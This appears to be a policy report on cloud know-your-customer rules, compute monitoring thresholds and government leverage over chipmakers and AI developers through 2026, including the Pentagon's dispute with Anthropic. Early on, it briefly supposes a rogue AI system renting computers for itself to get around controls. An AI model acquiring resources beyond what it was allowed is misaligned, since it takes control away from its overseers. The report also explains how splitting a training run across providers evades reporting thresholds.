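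The provider would get automatic warnings when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that crossed it without passing the checks would lose access. The government could also direct a provider to pause or stop supplying anyone who violated the scheme. Egan and Heim thought the identity checks might also prevent a rogue AI system from renting computers for itself.

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, Heim and Egan told the Commerce Department that they preferred controls on renting compute to controls on chips, because a provider can restrict or shut off rented compute at any stage. They opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese customers, which a House bill had proposed in July 2023. They argued that those customers would go to foreign providers or build their own data centers, and that the United States would lose both the business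 and its ability to see what the customers were doing.

Banking offers a mixed precedent. American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, but regulators did not enforce this rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but so did evasion, as customers broke their deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. American financial firms also spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. A cloud scheme should cost far less, since it would involve a few dozen companies at most, but it would encourage the same kind of evasion.

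### Four jobs for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went beyond identity checks and described how providers could serve regulators as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a *securer*, the provider protects a developer's models, algorithms and data from theft. It guards the building, patches the hardware, runs firewalls and keeps customers' systems apart. Large providers' usual measures are enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but Heim and colleagues thought they were almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state. Security also depends on the developer, since a provider can't protect a customer whose staff give away their passwords.

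A *record keeper* stores information about who used which machines and for how long, most of which providers already need for billing. Providers would give governments anonymous totals for planning, but would disclose details only if the law required a report or investigators had a warrant. After an accident, the records could help investigators identify who built the system that caused it.

A *verifier* checks what customers claim. Suppose a developer must tell the government before it trains a model above a certain size, and it says it used its compute on several small models. The provider can compare that claim with the developer's pattern of compute use and report any mismatch to the regulator. Spot checks might be enough for ordinary customers, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

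An *enforcer* restricts the supply of compute. It might withhold compute until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained a license, slow down a suspicious job while someone investigates, or close the account. Closing an account is easy and routine, but a provider currently can't stop one particular model and leave the customer's other work alone unless it looks at the customer's code or data.

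Heim and colleagues wanted to keep the provider's roles as enforcer and verifier separate. In Kraakman's terms, the enforcer is a bouncer, while the verifier is closer to a chaperone. As an enforcer, a provider might cut off a customer based on police intelligence, even if it had noticed nothing wrong itself. As a verifier, it might find a violation and leave the punishment to the regulator.

The scheme is weak where the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to internal use as well, so that a company could not avoid them by saying it is not a customer. But Google would then be verifying itself, and a regulator would need some other way to check what it reported.

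### What a provider can see

Cloud providers know a good deal about a customer's work without reading any of it. Heim and colleagues described what information providers collect, based on published privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | What it reveals | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Often |
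| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power consumption, network traffic between machines | The kind of work, and roughly how much | Yes | Partly, but the work probably runs slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, more precisely | Some do | Partly, but the work probably runs slower |
| Code, training data, settings | What the model is and what it learned from | No | The provider cannot normally see it |

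Large training runs have a recognizable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular ways and send little to the outside internet, whereas a model serving the public exchanges data with its users all day. Researchers trained a classifier on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs at MIT that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to commercial data centers, where hardware and software vary much more. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

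Power use, network traffic and chip counts can't show whether a model is dangerous. A model designed to help biologists and one designed to help make a biological weapon might use the same number of chips for the same number of days. The difference is in the data and the code, which the large providers promise not to read. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes how they keep that promise. Customers of Amazon and Microsoft can hold their own encryption keys, so the provider stores data it can't decrypt. The large providers also offer "confidential computing", which processes data inside an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's staff can't access.

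### The arithmetic of a large training run

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A provider can estimate whether a customer has reached it from the number of chips, the time, and the useful speed of each chip:

total operations = chips × seconds × useful operations per second per chip.

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴, or 40% of the peak, is a reasonable figure for useful work. The run then needs

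10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, that takes 2.5 million seconds, which is about 29 days. With 25,000 chips it takes about 116 days.

Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. That would produce about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations by the method above, so their estimate is on the cautious side. Either way, an order for tens of thousands of connected chips goes through a sales team and a long negotiation, and the provider knows about it months ahead.

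The billing figure gives only an upper limit. A customer with 100,000 chips for 29 days might have trained one large model, trained twenty small ones, or answered questions from the public. The provider also needs the power and traffic data to tell these apart.

### Splitting a run across several providers

A developer that wants to avoid a report could divide the same training run among four providers. It could use all four at once, or train on one for a week, copy the half-finished model to the next and continue.

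| Arrangement | Operations at each provider | Useful operations per second at each provider |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, 100,000 chips for 29 days | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Four providers at once, 25,000 chips each for 29 days | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Four providers in turn, 100,000 chips each for about 7 days | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

A developer could split its work among four providers by using them one after another or all at once. Either way, each provider would see only a quarter of the threshold and have nothing to report, and that would also be too little to trigger Egan and Heim's warning at 50%. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers also track computing speed. This would expose a developer that used the providers one after another, because an order for 100,000 chips is conspicuous even for a week, but not one that used all four at once with a quarter of the chips at each.

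Regulators could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for each provider, but a developer could still avoid it by splitting a 10²⁶ training run among eleven providers, and the rule would cover many more ordinary customers. Combining the records of all providers would be more reliable, but someone would have to hold the combined register and recognize when customers with different names belong to the same owner, which is why Egan and Heim wanted beneficial owners identified. Combining records would also produce false alarms, since a company that serves its users from four clouds may pass 10²⁶ without training a large model.

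Antitrust law may forbid competing cloud providers from swapping lists of customers. Egan and Heim wanted official guidance or a statute to permit the exchange, and noted that American antitrust agencies had already accepted companies sharing information about cyberattacks. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Amazon and Google, which compete with some of their customers, could learn from a shared register when a rival was about to train its next model.

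In 2023 and 2024, a technical constraint on training made regulation easier. The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, so developers strongly preferred to keep them in one place. Splitting a run among four companies' data centers would have been slow and awkward. Regulators have since stopped relying on this constraint. A US rule of November 2026 counts separate data centers together when a network joins them into one system.

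### American rules on cloud customers

Donald Trump started the American effort in January 2021, at the end of his first term, when he ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify and record the identities of people opening accounts. The order was aimed at foreign hackers.

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 added three reporting requirements for AI. Developers had to report their own large training runs. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its existence and location. Cloud providers had to report foreign customers who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The reporting threshold for clusters was high, equal to about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The owner of a 60,000-H100 cluster would not have had to report it, though by the calculation above it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days.

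The Commerce Department published a proposed rule on January 29, 2024 that would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify every foreign customer. Reports on training runs would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses. The government could have made a provider restrict an account, or all accounts from a country, but only in response to a pattern of malicious hacking. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the rule gave the government no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might do harm later, and no power over models trained by Americans.

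The department took comments until April 29, 2024. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected final rules by the end of that year, but the department had issued none when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The proposed identity checks kept part of their legal basis because they also rested on Trump's 2021 order, but they have remained a proposal.

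In its last week, the Biden administration tried a much broader approach. On January 15, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued what became known as the AI diffusion rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that treated groups of countries differently and made it easier for approved data centers to buy the chips. It also controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it remained in the regulations until the bureau formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

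Members of Congress have also tried to address rented chips directly. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use of an item if that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Latham & Watkins noted that the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) reported that it was still moving through Congress at the end of July. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, supported the bill's aim but criticized the Senate version, which dates from December 2025, for defining cloud services too narrowly.

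In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS (2026) in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*. Providers could ignore it if they preferred not to look into a profitable customer's activities.

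In a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), the sponsors of the Senate bill had argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. In November 2026 the bureau addressed remote access by adding a license condition to chip exports. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will supply significant compute to firms headquartered in China or certain other countries. An overseas operator that takes on such customers later also needs a license. Operators that already had such customers on November 19 must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

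Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers far smaller customers than the safety proposals did. The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which share work over a network, but apparently not across unconnected operators. A Chinese company might therefore stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators.

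The rule took effect immediately, though the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Because it regulates exports and transfers of chips, it does not clearly cover chips that have never left the United States, and the House bill would still matter for those. It also does not address the domestic safety risks that concerned Egan and Heim. As of early December 2026, no federal rule requires cloud providers to identify American customers who train frontier models.

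### Surveillance and confidentiality

Lu's main objection is that monitoring could become a back door. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report models with capabilities useful for hacking, but it didn't specify how to determine those capabilities. A provider can't judge them from electricity use, so to comply it might have to open the customer's files and, if they were encrypted, build a way around the encryption.

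Lu argues that this could violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Like the First Amendment, it does not bind private companies, but a provider that searches a customer's files only because the government requires it may count as the government's agent. American courts give less protection to information that people have voluntarily given to a company. Lu accepts that this lower protection probably applies to chip-hours and payment details, which the provider needs for its own business. She thinks it does not apply to encrypted content, because a customer who encrypts data has deliberately tried to keep the provider out. She also thinks that agreeing to a provider's terms of service does not always amount to consent, since that depends on how clear and specific the terms are.

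Lu's second argument concerns the provider's own First Amendment rights. The government can usually require a company to disclose routine facts, but Lu thinks it has a weaker legal case when it demands a subjective opinion, such as whether a customer's model is dangerous. She also thinks an order to write decryption software would probably be compelled speech, because computer code can express ideas. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the courts never settled the question.

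The proponents had anticipated much of this. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to work from chip-hours, without access to code or data. Heim and colleagues rejected direct access to customers' files as unacceptable, and stressed that the duties would fall on a few large corporations, not on individuals. To check details such as whether a developer had run a required safety test, they hoped to adapt confidential computing so that sealed hardware would confirm that the test had taken place and reveal nothing else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated the method in commercial use.

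Lu and the proponents therefore agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. She considers reports of processing power and training time constitutional and asks for narrow rules that protect privacy. But those reports show only how big a model is. A government worried about what the model can do will want broader reporting, which the 2024 proposal already included.

### The same powers in other hands

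Privacy safeguards limit what a provider learns about a customer's work, but they do much less to limit what a government does with the information the provider still has. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that reporting duties had to be weighed against the risk of misuse and government overreach, and that risk is greatest in the parts of the scheme that make it effective.

A combined register would prevent developers from hiding a training run by splitting it among providers. It would also show officials how much compute each developer gets from each supplier, which would help them decide which supplier to pressure and estimate how much a cut-off would disrupt the developer's work. A developer that used five providers to protect itself from government pressure would have to disclose that arrangement to the government.

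Without legal limits, a government could use the register and the power to suspend supply to punish a political opponent as well as to stop a dangerous training run. Officials would write the high-risk profile, and they could revise it to fit a developer that had criticized them or refused a military contract. A formal order to pause that developer's account would leave the provider little choice, and would give it a better defense against a breach-of-contract claim than an informal threat would. A statute could reduce the danger by listing the permitted grounds for suspension and giving the developer a hearing first, although a hearing might take too long in a real emergency.

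## Chipmakers' hold over developers and governments' hold over chipmakers, 2025–2026

A chipmaker can generally withhold only future shipments, whereas a cloud provider can stop a developer's current service. But a growing developer needs more chips next year than it has now, and only a handful of companies can supply them. Those companies in turn depend on governments, above all the US government, for permission to export and relief from tariffs.

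### What a chipmaker can do to a developer

The simplest way for a chipmaker to pressure a customer is to deliver late. Buyers have wanted more advanced AI chips than TSMC could make, so Nvidia and its competitors have had to choose whose orders to fill first, and a customer kept waiting can't easily tell whether it is being punished or chips are just scarce. Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip company Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that buyers feared Nvidia would slow their orders if it learned they were talking to competitors. Nvidia, which hired Ross in December 2025, usually answers such complaints by saying that it wins on merit and customers can choose what suits them.

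Late chips cost developers money because developers make commitments so far in advance. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. It has also begun to lease buildings before committing to the chips for them, and some of its power and data-center contracts run for 20 years. If the chips don't arrive, Anthropic has to pay for a building it can't use. It has some protection because it runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and the same building can house any of them.

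A developer can also rent substitute capacity at short notice if it can afford to. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. According to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, its amended filing attributed the loss mainly to a $2 billion charge for a donation program and $5 billion of short-term compute that "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. No supplier had cut Anthropic off, but a developer that had lost its allocation would have to rent in the same market with less time to negotiate.

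Withholding software and repairs works more slowly. The developer could keep using the drivers and programming tools it already had, but it would miss security fixes and later improvements. Some of its hardware would also fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, faulty processors interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a fleet would have about six faults per 100 chips each year, though some of those chips would work again after a restart.

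A chipmaker can also give one developer its newest generation of chips first. The other developers still get chips, but slower or less efficient ones, and would struggle to prove that anyone had wronged them.

### A year without new chips

A developer that loses its supply of new chips can serve just as many users the next day, and the damage appears only as competitors grow.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grows at the same rate if additions have grown steadily for long enough and owners retire few old chips. For example, if the world added 100 units last quarter and about 80, 63, 50 and so on in the quarters before it, the total is roughly 489 units. Over the next four quarters it adds 126, 158, 199 and 250 units, which brings the total to 1,222,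 or 2.5 times as much.

Let *s* be a developer's share of the total, and let everyone else's capacity grow by a factor *G* while the developer's stands still. Its new share is

*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *G*).

A developer that starts with 10% therefore ends the year with 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 2.5), or about 4.3%.

| What happens to the developer's supply | Share at the end |
|---|---|
| It grows as fast as everyone else's | 10% |
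| It gets half its planned chips for a year | 7.2% |
| It gets no new chips for six months | 6.6% |
| It gets no new chips for a year | 4.3% |
| It gets no new chips for two years | 1.7% |

The 10% starting share is hypothetical. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total in May at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so the developer would start with 2 million. It would still have all of them at the end. Better software would let it do more with them, though its rivals would make similar gains. The two-year figure is the least certain, because growth may slow.

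Huawei's experience fits this pattern, and it also shows that slow pressure gives the target time to find another supplier. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended American export rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped taking its orders. Huawei's existing phones kept working, and it lived off a stockpile of chips for months. It had been the world's largest phone maker that spring, but in 2021 its revenue fell by about 29%, partly because it had sold its Honor brand. By 2023, however, it was selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

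### Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Broadcom and TSMC

Nvidia's chips accounted for roughly 60% of the world's AI computing power in early 2026. Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centers, came second and Amazon's Trainium third. Neither Google nor Amazon publishes how many chips it makes, so any more detailed breakdown is guesswork.

The four largest owners of compute at the end of 2025 were Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Google held the most, which Epoch AI attributes to its TPUs. In its method notes, Epoch AI (2026) counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium chip as Amazon's, but it plans to revisit this because Broadcom was about to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Delivered chips keep working even if the chipmaker stops supplying new ones. This doesn't protect a developer that rents Trainium chips in Amazon's cloud, because Amazon could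 withhold new chips and also switch off the old ones.

Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into chips that a factory can make. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide, puts Broadcom's share of the market for designing custom AI chips at about 70% and its competitor Marvell's at about 25%, though these figures are best treated as rough. Broadcom also sells the switches that connect AI chips. Broadcom designed one of its networking chips to link more than a million processors across data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

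Anthropic's reliance on Broadcom is growing fast. Investment analysts at 22V Research (2026) estimated that Anthropic had about 2 gigawatts of compute, measured by the electricity the data centers draw, at the start of 2026. They took Broadcom's September call with investors to mean that Anthropic would want 5 gigawatts from Broadcom in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs still depends on TSMC. But TSMC sells to chip designers and often can't know which developer will use a given Nvidia processor. A chip designed for a single developer, such as the one OpenAI announced with Broadcom in October 2025, is much easier to single out.

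### Nvidia's stakes and Broadcom's leases

Nvidia invests in its customers. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. The companies never completed that deal, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in a funding round instead. Nvidia also committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic in November 2025, when Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of compute running on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's cloud. It has also bought shares in Elon Musk's xAI. An analyst at Morningstar says Nvidia backs large debts for OpenAI, which buys Nvidia chips in return.

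These stakes give Nvidia a reason to keep several competing developers in business, and that reason may be stronger than the one its sales provide. In the model from the first section, a supplier resists a threat when the customer's value, *V*, is high. But when chips are scarce, a chipmaker that drops one developer can sell the same chips to another and lose almost nothing. A shortage therefore makes a chipmaker easier for a government to pressure, unless the chipmaker has invested in the targeted developer.

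Broadcom has a large financial exposure to Anthropic. In June 2026 it set up a financing platform with Apollo and another investment firm, starting with a $35 billion deal (Apollo 2026). A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A second deal followed on October 26, described in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). In that deal, Broadcom provides "residual value support" equal to the senior debt, which is repaid first. Roughly, if Anthropic stopped paying and the used chips sold for less than that debt, Broadcom would have to help cover the gap.

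Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of that in notes in place of cash, according to a Reuters story published by KSL (*Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*). Under the contract, the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Interest compounds quarterly, so $10 billion of notes grows in a year to $10.93 billion at 9% and $11.36 billion at 13%.

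The more serious danger for Anthropic is a default. KSL reports that certain missed payments or other breaches could make much of the lease due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom may have conflicts of interest because it is both supplier and financier. Amazon's terms also link chips to credit. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic can draw on an Amazon credit facility only as Amazon meets its targets for delivering compute, so a late delivery could delay the loan too.

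The leases probably make it harder for a government to turn Broadcom against Anthropic. Broadcom would lose a customer that stands to become its largest for compute in 2027, and it might also have to pay the lenders. But Anthropic doesn't own the leased chips, and their owner could try to take them back after a default. Leased chips therefore give a developer less protection than chips it has bought, but more than rented servers. A request from an official would not count as a default, whereas either side can end Anthropic's cloud agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice without a default.

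### Export licenses and a share of the revenue

The US government's strongest hold on chipmakers comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For national security or foreign policy reasons, the Commerce Department can require a license to send an item abroad or from one foreign country to another. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. The act also exempts most of these decisions from ordinary court review, so a chipmaker that can't get a license has little choice but to negotiate.

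In April 2025 the department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within earlier limits, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses. In August Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20%.

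The legal basis was doubtful, because the 2018 act forbids fees for license applications and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement. There was also little revenue to share, because Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its stronger H200 in China in exchange for a 25% share. His administration found a sounder way to collect the money this time. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and a January 2026 rule required independent testing in the United States before they went to China, so the government could charge a 25% tariff when they arrived for testing.

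That rule also required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers. Congress had considered going further with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers the first chance to buy advanced chips, but left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025. Both measures favored American developers as a group, but officials had begun to tell chipmakers which customers to serve first.

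Nvidia does not need an export license to sell chips to a data center in Texas. The department could still put pressure on an American developer by holding up chips for its overseas sites, or by threatening a chipmaker's unrelated sales. The 15% deal makes the second possibility easier to imagine, because officials who will trade a license for money might also trade one for help against a developer. There is no public evidence that they have tried.

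### Tariffs and the Intel stake

Under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the president can tax or restrict imports of a product once the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. The act sets no maximum rate. Trump's January 2026 tariff of 25 percent on certain advanced chips exempted those bound for American data centers, so most developers' costs did not change. If he had dropped the exemption, a supplier importing $20 billion of covered chips would have owed $5 billion.

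A tariff applies to goods rather than to a named customer, so it is hard to use against a single developer. Exemptions are more flexible, because an administration can choose their conditions. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips but promised to exempt companies that were building factories in the United States, and an administration could attach other conditions in private.

That same month the government agreed to take almost 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already awarded the company in grants. Two weeks earlier Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who kept his job. Despite the stake's size, the government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel makes few of the chips that frontier developers use, so the stake would matter more if Intel became a serious alternative to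 TSMC as a manufacturer.

### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress must periodically renew, lets the president put contracts that promote the national defense ahead of all others. Agencies do this by giving an order a rating. A company that receives a rated order must generally accept it, fill it before unrated orders where their delivery dates conflict, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. If complying makes a company miss another customer's deadline, the act protects it from claims for damages.

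Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to deliver this quarter and has promised 40,000 of them to one developer. The Pentagon then places a rated order for 30,000. Nvidia could cut every customer's delivery by 30%, leaving the developer with 28,000 chips, or take all 30,000 from the developer, leaving it with 10,000. The rating requires Nvidia to fill the Pentagon's order first, but Nvidia can largely decide whose orders to delay. An official could influence that choice with a quiet suggestion, and the developer would have trouble suing over it.

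The government does have to buy the chips. The act also gives the president a broader power to allocate materials. To use it to control the general civilian market, the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. With such a finding, officials might ration AI chips among developers. An American rating doesn't bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, though it could bind TSMC's Arizona plant and Nvidia.

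Presidents have used priority powers on manufacturers, most visibly in 2020, when Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators. No president is publicly known to have used them to divert AI chips from a developer.

### Location checks in chips

Delivered chips would offer less protection if their maker could still control them. The closest proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. It would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported, and would require exporters to report any that turned up in the wrong place. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

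One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the answer came from within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer without copying or moving the key.

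A location check doesn't disable a chip by itself, but if a chip had to pass one before each month's work, its maker, and any government able to press the maker, could cut off the chip's user much as a cloud provider can cut off a customer. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would create security holes for hackers to exploit. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over fears that its H20 chip already contained such features. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

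### No known case against a domestic developer

The United States has openly used chipmakers against foreign companies, first Huawei and then Chinese AI developers generally. No government is publicly known to have used a chipmaker to punish or coerce a frontier developer in its own country, but this is only limited evidence that none has, because a late shipment looks the same whatever the reason. In February 2026, the defense secretary told all military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, the broadest American attempt to turn a developer's business partners against it. The order covered chipmakers with Pentagon contracts, but it also covered cloud providers, which could have cut Anthropic off much sooner than the chipmakers could.

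## The Pentagon's move to separate Anthropic from its business partners, February–November 2026

The defense secretary's order to military contractors resulted from a disagreement over contract terms. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work that Anthropic delivered through partners' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could choose and attack a target by itself.

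These limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Officials showed no sign of concern. They gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

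In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI service contracts.

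Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to the military, even though the second implied that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

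### A ban wider than the statutes

On the afternoon of February 27, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

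A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a company's products endanger government systems, and it restricts their use in government contracts. Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* compared Anthropic's designation with earlier American measures against Huawei and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He relied on two statutes, both much narrower than his post.

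| | Hegseth's post, February 27 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | Anthropic's | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the secretary can stop | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Anthropic's products in purchases for national-security systems | Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work |
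| Contractors' private business | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Court that reviews it | Federal trial court | Federal trial court | Appeals court in Washington only |

Congress passed the first of these laws in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers would slip malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, so an aircraft maker's accountants could presumably keep using Claude for the company's books. Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more broadly, but it too concerns what an agency buys and what its contractors use in working for it.

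Anthropic responded that a designation under section 3252 "cannot affect how contractors use Claude to serve other customers", in a statement quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. After the formal notice arrived, Amodei said it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

The closest precedent the law firm Venable could find for Hegseth's version was the 2018 "Huawei ban", which stops contractors from using certain Chinese telecommunications equipment even in work unrelated to the government. But Congress put that ban in a statute, and it restricts what contractors use. Hegseth's ban had no such statute and also covered what contractors sold to Anthropic, including compute.

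### What the ban would have required of Anthropic's suppliers

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all did business with the military, so the post covered them. Taken literally, it would have required this:

| Company | Main dealings with Anthropic | What the post would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Rents it compute, sells Claude through Bedrock, owns shares | Shut down its servers, remove Claude from Bedrock, and perhaps sell the shares |
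| Google | Rents it compute, sells Claude through its cloud, owns shares | The same |
| Microsoft | Has a $30 billion compute contract with it, sells Claude in its own products, agreed to invest | Cancel the contract, take Claude out of its products, and drop the investment |
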